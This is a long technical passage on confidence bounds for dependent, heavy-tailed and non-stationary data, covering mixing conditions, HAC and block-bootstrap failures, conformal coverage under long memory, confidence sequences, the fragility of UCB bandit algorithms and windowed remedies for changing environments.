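Proofs for dependent data usually assume that the series mixes, meaning that its distant future is nearly independent of its past. The strong mixing coefficient for a gap of m steps is the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)| over all events A in the past and all events B at least m steps later. A series is strongly mixing if this coefficient falls to zero as m grows. β-mixing and φ-mixing are stricter conditions.

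Zadorozhnyi, Blanchard and Carpentier (2019), in *Restless dependent bandits with fading memory*, use a related coefficient, Φ(k), which limits how far knowledge of the past can shift the expected loss k steps ahead. For losses between 0 and 1, they obtain a Hoeffding-type bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed mean is within

D · √(2 ln(4√e/δ)/n), where D = 1 + 80 · Σⱼ j^(−3/2) · [Φ(1) + … + Φ(j)],

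of the true mean, with j running from 1 to n. For independent data D is 1. If Φ(k) falls as a power of k greater than 1/2, D levels off as n grows, and the margin still shrinks as 1/√n. If it falls more slowly, D may grow without limit.

Even under mild dependence, this guarantee requires a very large sample. If Φ(k) halves at every step, D is about 160, and a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 100 million observations. In an autoregression with φ = 1/2, where the correlation halves at every step, the variance formula reduces the effective sample size only by a factor of three. The difference comes from the bound's conservative constants, which make it hold at every sample size for every series with those values of Φ(k).

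An evaluator also needs numerical values for the mixing coefficients, because many learning bounds assume the analyst knows them, not just that they shrink (*Estimating β-mixing coefficients*, 2011). In a companion paper, *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011), McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish observed that researchers never tested their mixing assumptions and had no method for estimating the coefficients from data, and they supplied the first estimator for β-mixing.

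Later tests also require assumptions. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) gives a test of whether the mixing coefficients stay below a chosen rate. With a large enough sample, the test gives the correct answer if the coefficients have a finite sum, which is itself an assumption about dependence. A second test, of whether that sum stays below a threshold, doesn't need this condition but still requires a stationary series. Estimating the corresponding sum for φ-mixing from a single record was still a research topic in September 2026, when *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) appeared.

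A record of n observations contains no two more than n − 1 steps apart, so any claim about dependence across longer gaps is an extrapolation. Correlation that is the same between every pair of losses is even harder to detect. Suppose each loss is the sum of independent noise and a shared component that takes one value for the whole test. The losses then scatter independently around a shifted mean, and their sample autocorrelation is close to zero. Detecting the shared component requires several tests, each with its own value of that component.

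Some harmless series also fail to mix. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, give an example built from coin flips. The series starts with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step moves every digit one place to the right and puts the result of a new coin flip, 0 or 1, in first place. The correlation halves at every step, so averages behave well. But no digit disappears, and today's first digit is the 101st digit a hundred steps later. The events "today's first digit is 1" and "the 101st digit is 1 a hundred steps later" are therefore the same event, with probability 1/2. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 1/4. The same argument works for any gap, so the mixing coefficient is always at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

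Zhai and colleagues instead use the functional dependence measure, which is how much a later observation changes when one random input changes. In the example, changing one coin flip alters the value k steps later by at most 2^(−k−1). Another option, ψ-weak dependence, limits the covariance between smooth functions of the past and of the future. Diop and Kengne (2022), in *Statistical learning for ψ-weakly dependent processes*, show that this condition covers many series that do not mix. Both conditions are easier than mixing to derive from a model of how the data arise, but the evaluator then has to trust that model.

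### Standard corrections and where they fail

Two common methods estimate the effect of dependence from the data. The first computes an autocorrelation-robust (HAC) standard error. It estimates the covariances between observations up to a maximum gap L, adds them with weights that decline with the gap, and ignores the rest. The second, the moving-block bootstrap, picks random blocks of L consecutive observations, joins them into an artificial series of the original length, and recomputes the average. Repeating this many times shows how much the average varies. For short memory, both methods work in large samples if L grows more slowly than n, because blocks of length L then become long enough to contain nearly all the correlation, and there are still many of them.

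When the correlation is strong, HAC tests can need very large samples to be reliable. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) simulated monthly temperature records with persistent short-memory errors and no acceleration. A nominal 5% HAC test wrongly found acceleration 12 to 14% of the time. Keeping that rate at 5% would have required a critical value of 2.5 to 2.6 instead of the usual 1.96. In *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, Preinerstorfer and Pötscher (2013) proved that a broad class of such tests in time-series regression can fail more severely. Unless the analyst restricts the possible correlations, the tests typically either reject true hypotheses with probability up to 1 or have almost no power in some cases. An adjustment they propose removes the false rejections in many settings.

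Under long memory, the block bootstrap underestimates the variance of the average, and more data makes the underestimate worse. For example, a million observations with H = 0.9 and a variance of 1 can be cut into 100 blocks of 10,000. The average of one block has variance 10,000^(−0.2), or about 0.16. The bootstrap treats the blocks as independent, so it divides this by 100 and estimates the variance of the overall average as 0.0016. The true variance is 1,000,000^(−0.2), or about 0.063, which is 40 times larger. The estimated standard error is therefore about a sixth of the correct one, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about a quarter of the time at best. In general, the estimated variance equals the true variance times (L/n)^(2H−1), where L is the block length and n is the number of observations. Since L/n has to shrink as n grows, the estimate becomes a smaller fraction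 of the true variance.

HAC errors fail for the same reason. They estimate the sum of all the covariances, and *A Unified Frequency Domain Cross-Validatory Approach to HAC Standard Error Estimation* (2021) points out that they are no longer consistent when that sum is infinite. (Changing conditions can imitate long memory and distort these tests too, according to *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021).)

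The block bootstrap can also get the shape of the distribution wrong. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2013), in *Block Sampling under Strong Dependence*, recount a 1993 result of Lahiri's that block-bootstrap averages are always normal in large samples, even for long-memory series whose true averages are not. They extend an alternative, block sampling, to a wide class of such series. The analyst treats each block as a small replica of the whole record, rather than joining blocks. The distribution of the rescaled block sums then approximates that of the full sum, whether or not it is normal.

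The rescaling depends on H, which the analyst can estimate by comparing the variance of block sums at two block lengths. Doubling the length multiplies this variance by 2^(2H), which is 2 for short memory and about 3.5 when H = 0.9. *Subsampling for General Statistics under Long Range Dependence* (2015) justifies a similar method for statistics other than averages when the underlying series is Gaussian. Choosing the block length is harder under long-range dependence than under short memory. *On optimal block resampling for Gaussian-subordinated long-range dependent processes* (2022) finds that the best length depends on the memory and on how the observations relate to the underlying series, and gives a rule for choosing it from data.

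### Coverage under long memory

Zhai and colleagues apply block sampling to conformal prediction. They take a fixed predictor, trained on separate data, and use n of its past errors to set a cutoff for 90% coverage. They then apply that cutoff to the next m cases. Realised coverage is the fraction of those cases whose outcomes fall within their predicted ranges. If it is 85%, the user wants to know whether the ranges are faulty or the shortfall is ordinary variation.

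The usual conformal guarantee, by contrast, concerns the probability of covering one new case. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under short memory, this probability differs from 90% by at most 2/n + 3(Θ²/4n)^(1/3), where Θ adds up the effects of a single random input on whether later errors exceed a threshold. In a simulation based on the coin-flip series, 4,096 calibration cases gave coverage of 90.19%. But with their limit on Θ for that series, the bound guarantees only that coverage is within about five percentage points of 90%, even with a million cases.

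Under short memory, realised coverage follows a central limit theorem. Its typical deviation from 90% is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m), because both the calibration and the test cases contribute error. In simulations of two models where the size of the fluctuations persists over time, with 524,288 calibration cases and as many test cases, realised coverage varied 1.40 and 1.97 times as much as under independence. Tests that ignored the dependence raised false alarms 16% and 32% of the time at a nominal 5%. The ordinary correction, a block-based standard error, brought these rates down to 5.5% and 5.6%, close to the nominal rate.

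The long-memory analysis assumes that the signed prediction errors form a Gaussian series in which each value is a weighted sum of past random inputs. The weights fall as j to the power −β, with β between 1/2 and 1, and the errors have H = 3/2 − β. A case counts as covered if the absolute error is below the cutoff, so the sign of the error does not matter. For Gaussian errors this makes the correlation between coverage outcomes proportional to the square of the correlation between errors at long gaps. Squaring makes it fade faster and produces three regimes:

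- If the errors have H below 0.75, the squared correlations have a finite sum. Realised coverage deviates from 90% by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, and its distribution approaches a normal one.
- At H = 0.75 exactly, the limit is still normal but the deviation shrinks slightly more slowly, as √(log n / n).
- If H is above 0.75, the deviation shrinks as n to the power 2H − 2, and the limit is no longer normal.

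The non-normal limit comes from a Rosenblatt process, which describes sums of squared long-memory Gaussian values. In the ordinary central limit theorem, many nearly independent contributions partly cancel. With long memory, the sums stay skewed however long the window is, because a slow drift in the errors affects the whole window and its square is always positive. The calibration and test windows also remain dependent on each other in the limit.

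Zhai and colleagues apply block sampling by taking pairs of short, adjacent windows throughout the calibration data. They set a cutoff on the first window of each pair and measure how far coverage on the second deviates from 90%. They then use the estimated memory to rescale these deviations to the full length. The user does not need to know which regime applies.

They compared this with the two standard corrections on 10,000 simulated series for each setting. Every test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

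| H of the prediction errors | Calibration cases | Block sampling | Block bootstrap | HAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4,096 | 8.9% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.6 | 1,048,576 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.75 | 4,096 | 10.1% | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| 0.75 | 1,048,576 | 4.3% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.9 | 4,096 | 13.9% | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| 0.9 | 1,048,576 | 5.65% | 44.4% | 43.8% |

At H = 0.9 the standard corrections get worse with more data, as the block calculation predicts. Realised coverage also remains very uncertain. With 2²⁰ (about a million) calibration cases and as many test cases, the middle 95% of coverage values ran from 84.3% to 94.0%. If the cases were independent, about 290 of each would give a range that wide.

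Block sampling is still unreliable in small samples, with a false-alarm rate of almost 14% at 4,096 cases. At a million cases and H = 0.9, its typical 95% range is 8.1 percentage points wide, narrower than the correct width of 9.7. The theory assumes stationary data and Gaussian errors. Zhai and colleagues describe what extending it to other errors would require, but they don't prove such an extension.

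Their real example uses hourly electricity demand in New England. They calibrated 90% ranges on 8,760 hours, roughly the year 2024, and tested them on the next 8,760. Realised coverage was about 91.2%. If the hours were independent, it should have fallen between 89.1% and 90.9%, so the standard test rejects the 90% target, with a p-value of about 0.009. Block sampling widens that range to between 84.4% and 93.5% and gives a p-value of 0.56, so it does not reject the target.

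The paper's two estimates of memory for these data disagree. A method that removes local trends gives a median H of 0.63, in the first regime, while the estimate behind the block-sampling range corresponds to H = 0.87, in the third. One possible reason is that the second method assumes the forecast errors average zero, so a persistent bias would look like memory. The conclusion seems to hold under the lower value, which would narrow the range to roughly 87.2% to 91.7%, still containing 91.2%. But with a range that wide, the test would also fail to flag forecast ranges that had become moderately too narrow. For a safety claim, a test that does not reject is therefore weak evidence that coverage is adequate.

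### Learning rates

Dependence also slows learning, though the slowdown can be small when the data have short memory. Diop and Kengne show that the gap between a trained predictor's risk and the best achievable risk shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, the usual rate for independent data, if the class of predictors is smooth enough for the number of inputs.

*Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization for Machine Learning under Long-Range Dependence* (Moldavskaya, 2026) derives exact rates for smooth models trained on long-memory Gaussian data. If the correlation between observations k steps apart falls as k to the power −α, the error in the parameters learned from n observations shrinks as n to the power −αm/2, apart from slowly varying factors. The rank m is 1 if the gradient of the loss has a linear component in the underlying series, and 2 if its leading component is quadratic. With a Hurst exponent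 H of 0.9, α is 0.2, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data at rank 1 and 32 times as much at rank 2, compared with four times for independent data.

Moldavskaya finds that weighting observations by a rising or falling power of time changes the constant but not the rate. At rank 1, the best such weights favour earlier observations and improve the estimate only modestly, while favouring recent observations can worsen it by much more. People usually favour recent data because conditions change, but the theory assumes a stationary series, which rules out such change.

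### Bounds that tolerate dependence

Some bounds avoid these problems by estimating a different quantity, the average conditional risk. An episode's conditional risk is its expected loss given everything that happened before it. Hoeffding's proof uses independence at only one step, which an analyst can replace by taking the episodes in order and subtracting the conditional risk from each loss. The difference has mean zero given the past, however strongly the episodes depend on one another, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma applies at every step, and the final bound is again exp(−2nt²).

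In the example of 10,000 episodes with an average loss of 0.030, the upper limit is still 0.0422 at 95% confidence without any assumption about dependence, but it now applies to the average of the 10,000 conditional risks.

Confidence sequences extend the idea to continuous monitoring. An ordinary confidence interval is valid at one sample size fixed in advance, and if an evaluator keeps recomputing it as data arrive, it will eventually miss the true value. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 95%, so the evaluator can stop at any time. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which implies that a gambler who starts with one dollar, cannot go into debt and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. For each candidate value of the mean, the analyst designs bets that would be fair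 or unfavourable if that value were correct, and rules the value out once the bets have turned one dollar into 20.

*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* builds such bets from the slowly growing function in Catoni's estimator. The analyst must supply a moment bound that now applies to each loss given the past. In a test that monitored heavy-tailed data over 800 observations, Catoni's fixed-sample interval soon exceeded its 5% error rate, but the confidence sequences did not. In another comparison, the Catoni-style sequence needed 246 observations to reach a precision that took 880 with a simpler method, which divides δ among all the sample sizes.

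The paper's main theorem assumes that the conditional mean of the losses never changes. The spread of the losses may depend on the past but their expected size may not, so losses at different times cannot be correlated. An extension lets the conditional mean change over time. In that setting, one of the paper's simpler sequences covers a weighted average of the conditional means, while the Catoni-style version gives only a joint region for the whole history of means. The paper leaves the shape of that region to future work.

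Other confidence sequences allow changing conditional means from the start. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) estimates the average conditional mean so far and requires neither independence nor a common mean. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) does the same for losses between 0 and 1 and does not restrict how that average changes. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives a large-sample version. For non-negative heavy-tailed losses, *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) constructs a lower limit that adapts even when the variance is infinite.

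The average conditional risk so far may differ greatly from the long-run or future risk. Suppose that a tenth of an agent's deployments are hostile, and that the agent fails in 30% of episodes in those deployments and 0.1% of episodes in the others. Its long-run failure rate is 3.1%. An evaluator who tests 10,000 episodes in one calm deployment sees about ten failures and gets an upper limit of about 1.3%. This limit is correct for the risks the agent met but too low for the long-run rate. Because nine-tenths of deployments are calm, about nine in ten tests of a single deployment would give a limit that is too low. Outcomes within a deployment have a correlation of about 0.27, so by the equal-correlation formula the 10,000 episodes are equivalent to fewer than four independent observations of the long-run rate.

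Long memory creates the same gap in a single stationary series. The observed average differs from the average conditional risk, which in turn differs from the long-run mean. A martingale bound controls only the first difference. With a million observations, H = 0.9 and losses measured in standard deviations, that difference is typically no more than 0.001, while the total error is about 0.25.

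## How do learning algorithms that trust confidence bounds go wrong?

A learning algorithm that acts on its confidence bounds uses them to choose which data to collect next. If an early bound makes a good option look bad, the algorithm stops trying that option and does not collect the data that would correct the mistake. In a fixed test, by contrast, a wrong bound does not change which data are collected.

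### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Suppose an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. Their rewards are independent and follow normal distributions with variance 1. The mean reward is 0.1 for A and 0 for B, so each choice of B adds 0.1 to the regret. The algorithm is given the variance but not the means. It follows the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which adds a margin to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the higher total. In round t the margin is √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option.

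Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the algorithm has tried A 700 times, with an average of 0.10, and B 300 times, with an average of 0. The margins are 0.14 and 0.21, which give totals of 0.24 for A and 0.21 for B, so the algorithm tries A. As it keeps trying A, A's margin shrinks, while B's grows slowly because of the logarithm. If the averages stayed the same, B's total would overtake A's at about round 1,320, and the algorithm would try B again.

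Over T rounds, the algorithm typically tries B about 2 ln T / Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between the true means. With Δ = 0.1, it tries B roughly 2,800 times in a million rounds, for a regret of 280. Always choosing B would give a regret of 100,000. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) calls an algorithm optimized if it reaches the lowest long-run expected regret that a 1985 theorem of Lai and Robbins allows, as this one does.

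### An unlucky start

If A's first reward is −4, which happens about once in 48,000 runs, A's total falls to −4 + √(2 ln t), and the algorithm does not try A again until about round 3,900. After a first reward of −5.3, it would not try A again for more than a million rounds. In general, if A's first n rewards average m below B's mean, the algorithm next tries A at about round exp(nm²/2).

An unusually good start for B does much less damage, because the algorithm then tries B more often and the extra trials bring its average back down. Fan and Glynn prove that, when regret is very large, the average reward from B, the inferior option, is almost certainly close to its true mean. An operator who watched only the incoming rewards during such a run would therefore see nothing unusual about B.

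Fan and Glynn's main theorem quantifies how often these runs occur. Even when all of an optimized algorithm's assumptions hold, the probability that its regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a fixed fraction of T. Here "roughly" means that the exponent on x approaches 1, though constants and logarithmic factors may differ. The theorem covers normal rewards with known variance and many other continuous distributions.

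1. Imagine a second world in which A's true mean is some negative number z. A is the worse option there, and an optimized algorithm tries it only about 2 ln T / z² times.
2. The algorithm responds only to the rewards it sees. If A's first 2 ln T / z² rewards in the real world look like draws from the second world, the algorithm gives nearly all its trials to B.
3. The chance that n rewards with a true mean of 0.1 look as if their mean were z is about exp(−n(0.1 − z)²/2).
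4. Putting n = 2 ln T / z² into this expression gives T to the power −(0.1 − z)²/z².

The exponent is −1.21 for z = −1 and −1.02 for z = −10, and it approaches −1 as z falls further. An almost total failure over T rounds therefore has a probability of about 1/T. Expected regret grows only as ln T, so by Markov's inequality the probability cannot be much higher.

A developer who simulated a few hundred runs of a million rounds would probably see regrets near 280 and no failures. But the average squared regret grows almost in proportion to T, and nearly all of it comes from runs the developer is unlikely to see.

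Binary rewards give regret a lighter tail because a reward can't fall below zero. With success rates of 50% and 40%, the probability that regret exceeds x falls as x to the power −1.36. The exponent moves back towards −1 as the two rates get closer.

### Wrong variance, ignored dependence

The 1/x law applies when the algorithm's assumptions are correct. Fan and Glynn prove that, for normal rewards, the exponent is the assumed variance divided by the true variance. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the probability of a regret above x falls only as 1/√x, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as √T. Ignoring constants, the chance of an almost total failure in a million rounds rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Their simulations, with true variances of up to four times the assumed one, agree with the formula.

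Dependence has the same effect. Suppose each option's rewards follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, and the algorithm knows their overall variance but treats them as independent. The tail exponent is then at most (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) in size, the same fraction that gives the effective sample size of an autoregression. The algorithm narrows its margins as if every reward were a full observation, so the tail becomes heavier as each reward adds less information. For φ = 0.5 the exponent is at most 1/3, so expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3). The bound appears to be exact in simulations.

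Fan and Glynn also calculate exponents for binary rewards that each depend on the one before. In every row of the table, the best option succeeds 80% of the time in the long run, but its successes and failures are more clustered in each successive row. The last three columns give the size of the exponent for three gaps between the best option and the second best.

| Success rate after a failure | Success rate after a success | Correlation between successive rewards | Gap 0.12 | Gap 0.08 | Gap 0.04 |
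|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 70% | 82.5% | 0.125 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 85% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.375 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Whenever the exponent is below 1, expected regret grows as a power of T instead of logarithmically. When the gap is 0.08, a correlation of 0.125 is enough to cause this, and few people would notice such a correlation in a record of successes and failures.

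### Widening the margin

Fan and Glynn's repair multiplies the logarithm in the margin by 1 + b, for some b above zero. With normal rewards, the margin becomes √(2(1 + b) ln t / n). The exponent grows in size from 1 to 1 + b, but the algorithm tries each inferior option 1 + b times as often. In the running example, b = 1 raises the typical regret over a million rounds from about 280 to 550 and cuts the chance of an almost total failure from around one in a million to around one in a trillion. No algorithm can achieve the lighter tail across all such problems with lower long-run regret.

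The wider margin also gives some protection against wrong assumptions. With b = 1, expected regret stays logarithmic for any light-tailed rewards whose variance factor (the σ² in the sub-Gaussian definition) is at most twice the assumed one. Fan and Glynn prove a similar result for rewards that take finitely many values and depend only on the previous reward, where a larger b tolerates more correlation. They have no such proof for autoregressive rewards, but in simulations with φ up to 0.45, setting 1 + b to 1.1 · (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) gave the intended exponent of about 1.1. Using that formula at φ = 0.5 would more than triple the number of trials spent on inferior options.

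A fixed b protects only against errors up to a fixed size, which the designer has to guess. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) show in *Bandit algorithms* that every algorithm with logarithmic regret has this limitation. They call an algorithm consistent over a class of rewards if its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, whichever rewards from the class it receives. An algorithm that is consistent over all light-tailed rewards, with no limit on their variance, has regret that grows faster than ln T in every problem. The same is true of an algorithm that is consistent over all bounded rewards when the bound is unknown.

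A very rare, very large reward could make any option the best, and an algorithm with logarithmic regret tries each inferior option too few times to rule this out. This reasoning resembles Bahadur and Savage's argument about means.

Ashutosh and colleagues therefore replace the constant in the margin with a function f(t) that grows without limit, but more slowly than any power of t. For light-tailed rewards of any variance, regret is of order f(T) · ln T, only slightly worse than logarithmic. But this guarantee takes effect only once f is large enough for the actual rewards. If f(t) = ln t and the true variance is 10, the margin stays narrower than the standard one until f reaches 20, after about 485 million rounds. They suggest adding a rough prior estimate of the variance to f, which shortens the delay if the estimate is good and does no lasting harm otherwise.

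### Long memory

Fan and Glynn's theorems on dependent rewards cover only short memory. They assume that

(1/n) · ln E[exp(θSₙ)], where Sₙ is the sum of an option's first n rewards,

approaches a limit as n grows, and that the limit is finite for every θ close to zero. For normal rewards with mean μ, the expression equals θμ + θ² · Var(Sₙ)/(2n). In an autoregression Var(Sₙ)/n settles down to a constant, so the condition holds. With long memory Var(Sₙ) grows as n to the power 2H, where H is above 1/2. The second term then grows without limit for every θ except zero, and the condition fails.

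The claim that the theorems do not apply is an inference from the variance formula, as is the following estimate of the consequences. Suppose that H = 0.75 and that, as Fan and Glynn assume, each option's series advances only when the algorithm tries it. If the algorithm has tried A 100 times, A's margin at round one million is 0.53. If those 100 rewards average at least 0.53 below B's mean, the algorithm will not try A again in the first million rounds. The chance of an average that low is about one in five billion with independent rewards. With H = 0.75 it is about one in 42, because the average of 100 rewards has a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.1. More generally, the probability of a long delay falls more slowly than any power of its length, which suggests that expected regret grows almost in proportion to T.

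A designer who knew H could use a margin of n^(H−1) · √(2 ln t), which shrinks at the correct rate. By the same reasoning, the algorithm would then need about (2 ln T / Δ²)^(1/(2−2H)) trials of B, which for H = 0.75 is the square of the usual number. With a million rounds and a gap of 1, it would need about 760 trials instead of 28, which may be acceptable. With a gap of 0.1, it would need about 7.6 million instead of 2,800, so a million rounds would be too few to tell the options apart.

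The closest proved result is by Zadorozhnyi and colleagues, who study rewards between 0 and 1 whose coefficient Φ(k) decays as k^(−α), with α below 1/2. They show that every algorithm has a regret of at least T^(1−α)/80 over T rounds in some problem of this kind. For α = 0.25, a hundred times as many rounds raises this lower bound about 32-fold, whereas worst-case regret under independence grows tenfold. The condition appears to allow some long-memory series with H = 1 − α, though the hardest problem may not be one of them.

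The paper's algorithm nearly matches the lower bound on regret, but it needs α as an input. In each stage, it cycles through all the remaining options. In this setting, an option's rewards keep evolving while the algorithm tries the others, so dependence weakens between two trials of the same option. As a result, the extra regret from dependence does not increase with the number of options.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

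Heavy tails also make an unlucky start much more likely. In the running example, a first reward below about −5.26 keeps the algorithm from choosing A again for a million rounds. The chance of such a reward is about one in 24 million if rewards are normal. It rises to about one in 750 if they have the same mean and variance but follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped and has a tail index of 3. This kind of failure is then over 30,000 times as likely, even though the algorithm assumes the correct variance.

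Bubeck and colleagues keep the UCB rule but replace the ordinary average and its margin with a robust estimator and its own margin. If the variance is finite and the algorithm knows a bound on it, regret is of order ln T / Δ for each inferior option, as with light tails. If only the moment of order 1 + ε is finite, regret still grows as ln T, but it depends on the gap as (1/Δ)^(1/ε). Halving the gap doubles the regret when ε = 1, quadruples it when ε = 0.5 and multiplies it by about a thousand when ε = 0.1. For the least favourable gap, regret grows roughly as T^(1/(1 + ε)), which is √T for finite variance and T^(2/3) for ε = 0.5.

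They also prove that no algorithm can do much better, using an example with two options. When ε = 0.5 and the gap between the options' average payoffs is 0.1, one option pays 25 with probability 0.008, the other pays 25 with probability 0.004, and both otherwise pay nothing. The first pays twice as much on average, but in most sets of 100 trials of either option, there is at most one payment.

In the worst case, the upper and lower limits still differ by a logarithmic factor. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* that robust UCB cannot avoid this factor. They give a different algorithm that achieves the best possible growth in T without knowing the moment bound, although it needs to know ε.

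An algorithm that knows neither number faces a harder limit. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, compare such an algorithm with the best one that knows both ε and the moment bound u. If u is unknown, the possible disadvantage grows without limit as the range of plausible values widens, though slowly. With finite variance, being unsure of u by a factor of 10,000 costs a factor of about 10 in worst-case regret. If ε is unknown, the disadvantage is at least of order T to the power 1/16, which is only about 2.4 at a million rounds. (Both figures ignore constants.)

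Most of this disadvantage disappears under the extra assumption that, for the best option, rewards larger in size than any given cutoff average zero or less. Discarding those rewards then never lowers the option's expected average, so the algorithm does not need a moment bound to allow for the bias. Genalti and colleagues use this assumption to build an algorithm that chooses its cutoff from the data and nearly matches the regret of algorithms that know ε and u.

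The assumption is implausible for an investor hoping for a rare windfall, but it holds when every reward is a loss with its sign reversed, because then no reward is positive. An agent that learns only to minimise harm could therefore use the method without knowing how heavy the tail is, as long as its losses are independent and some moment above the first is finite.

### Features and states

Many systems have too many options to try each one separately. A linear bandit algorithm describes each option by d features and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, so each trial gives information about many options. For heavy-tailed rewards, several papers treated a regret of order d · T^(1/(1+ε)) as the best possible. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) points out that the lower bound behind this belief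 used rewards whose moments grow with d. With moments held fixed, the paper proves a tighter upper bound and a new lower bound, both with the same growth in T as before. For ε = 0.5 and 1,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor that multiplies T^(2/3) falls from 1,000 to about 316, and no algorithm can bring it below about 100.

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state in which the agent acts next, so the agent has to learn the transitions between states as well as the rewards. When rewards are light-tailed, the transitions are harder to learn, and theorists often treat the rewards as known. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that when rewards have infinite variance, they become harder to learn than the transitions in long runs. The regret from learning transitions grows as √T, but the regret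 from learning rewards grows as T to the power 1/(1 + ε), and they prove that no algorithm can avoid the faster growth.

A designer cannot fix the problem just by giving the ordinary average a margin wide enough to be valid. The bounds must hold in every round, so the failure probability δ has to shrink over the run. The ordinary average's margin depends on a power of 1/δ, so it then widens faster than additional data can narrow it. In experiments, an algorithm using this margin soon chose actions almost at random.

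Truncating extreme rewards worked better. Zhuang and Sui added noise with a tail index of 1.1 to MountainCar, a standard simulated control task, and trained a neural-network agent in three ways. The agent whose cutoff rose with experience soon came close to the best possible policy. The agents with a fixed cutoff or no cutoff got stuck on worse policies. The method requires a value for ε, and they chose a cautious 0.05.

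On two smaller problems, with 30 runs of each algorithm, standard algorithms designed for light tails earned more at first than robust ones, because their narrow margins let them stop exploring sooner. The standard algorithms then settled on inferior policies and never found the best one, so a developer who compared the two groups early in training would have picked the wrong group.

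## Can a guarantee survive when the environment changes?

Heavy tails and long memory can both occur in a stationary environment. If the environment changes, a confidence bound that held under past conditions can fail under current ones.

Suppose an agent's failure rate rises steadily from 1% to 5% over 10,000 independent episodes because its users keep giving it harder tasks. The evaluator sees about 300 failures, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 4.2% at 95% confidence. That limit is valid for the average rate during the test, but the rate reaches 5% by the end. If the rise continues, the next 10,000 episodes will average 7%.

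Using more of the old data makes the problem worse. The average over the latest n episodes lags behind the current rate by about 0.000002 × n, while the margin, 1.22/√n, shrinks as n grows. Beyond about 7,200 episodes the lag exceeds the margin, so the limit typically falls below the current rate. An evaluator who knew the speed of the drift could add the lag to the margin, and the total would be smallest, at 0.027, with a window of about 4,500 episodes. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and the total would double.

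Past data cannot establish a limit on future change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, point out that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future performance could take any possible value, regardless of past data. Theorists usually cap either the number of switches between stationary periods or the total amount of change. The cap on total change, called a variation budget, V, applies to the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any option's mean reward from one round to the next. A failure rate that rises from 1% to 5% adds 0.04 to this sum, whether it jumps once or rises gradually over 10,000 steps.

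Regret also needs a new definition. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best option in each round instead of the single best option overall.

### The cost of settling on one option

An algorithm again chooses between options A and B for a million rounds. The rewards are normal with variance 1, but the means are now 1 for A and 0 for B. The UCB rule tries B about 28 times, so its regret is about 28. Garivier and Moulines proved a lower bound that shows how much regret trying B so rarely can cause if B later improves. A simplified version of their argument follows.

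1. Divide the run into 56 blocks of about 17,900 rounds. The algorithm tries B 28 times on average, so in at least one block the expected number of trials is 1/2 or less. It therefore has at least an even chance of never trying B in that block.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until that block begins, when B's mean jumps from 0 to 2.
3. Until the algorithm tries B, it sees the same rewards in both environments. In the second one, too, it has at least an even chance of choosing A throughout the block.
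4. Each of those choices costs 1, so the expected regret is at least half of 17,900, or about 8,900.

By the same argument, an algorithm with regret R over T rounds in the fixed environment has regret of at least about T/(4R) after some switch. If R grows only as ln T, regret after the switch grows as T/ln T, which is nearly linear. No algorithm can keep both regrets below √T/2, or 500 in this example.

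Here the algorithm misses an improvement in an option it has abandoned. If the option in use gets worse, the data show it, but an average over the whole history changes slowly. Suppose A's mean drops from 1 to −1 halfway through the run. After another 409,000 trials, A's average is still 0.1, and in that time the UCB rule has tried B fewer than 3,000 times.

### Windows, discounts and restarts

The usual remedy is to discount or discard old rewards. Sliding-window UCB averages only the rewards from the last W rounds. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor such as 0.999 in each round, which gives it a memory of about 1,000 rounds. A restarting algorithm discards everything at set intervals. All of these algorithms have to keep exploring, even if nothing changes. With a window of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm in the example would try B about 1,800 times in a million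 rounds instead of 28.

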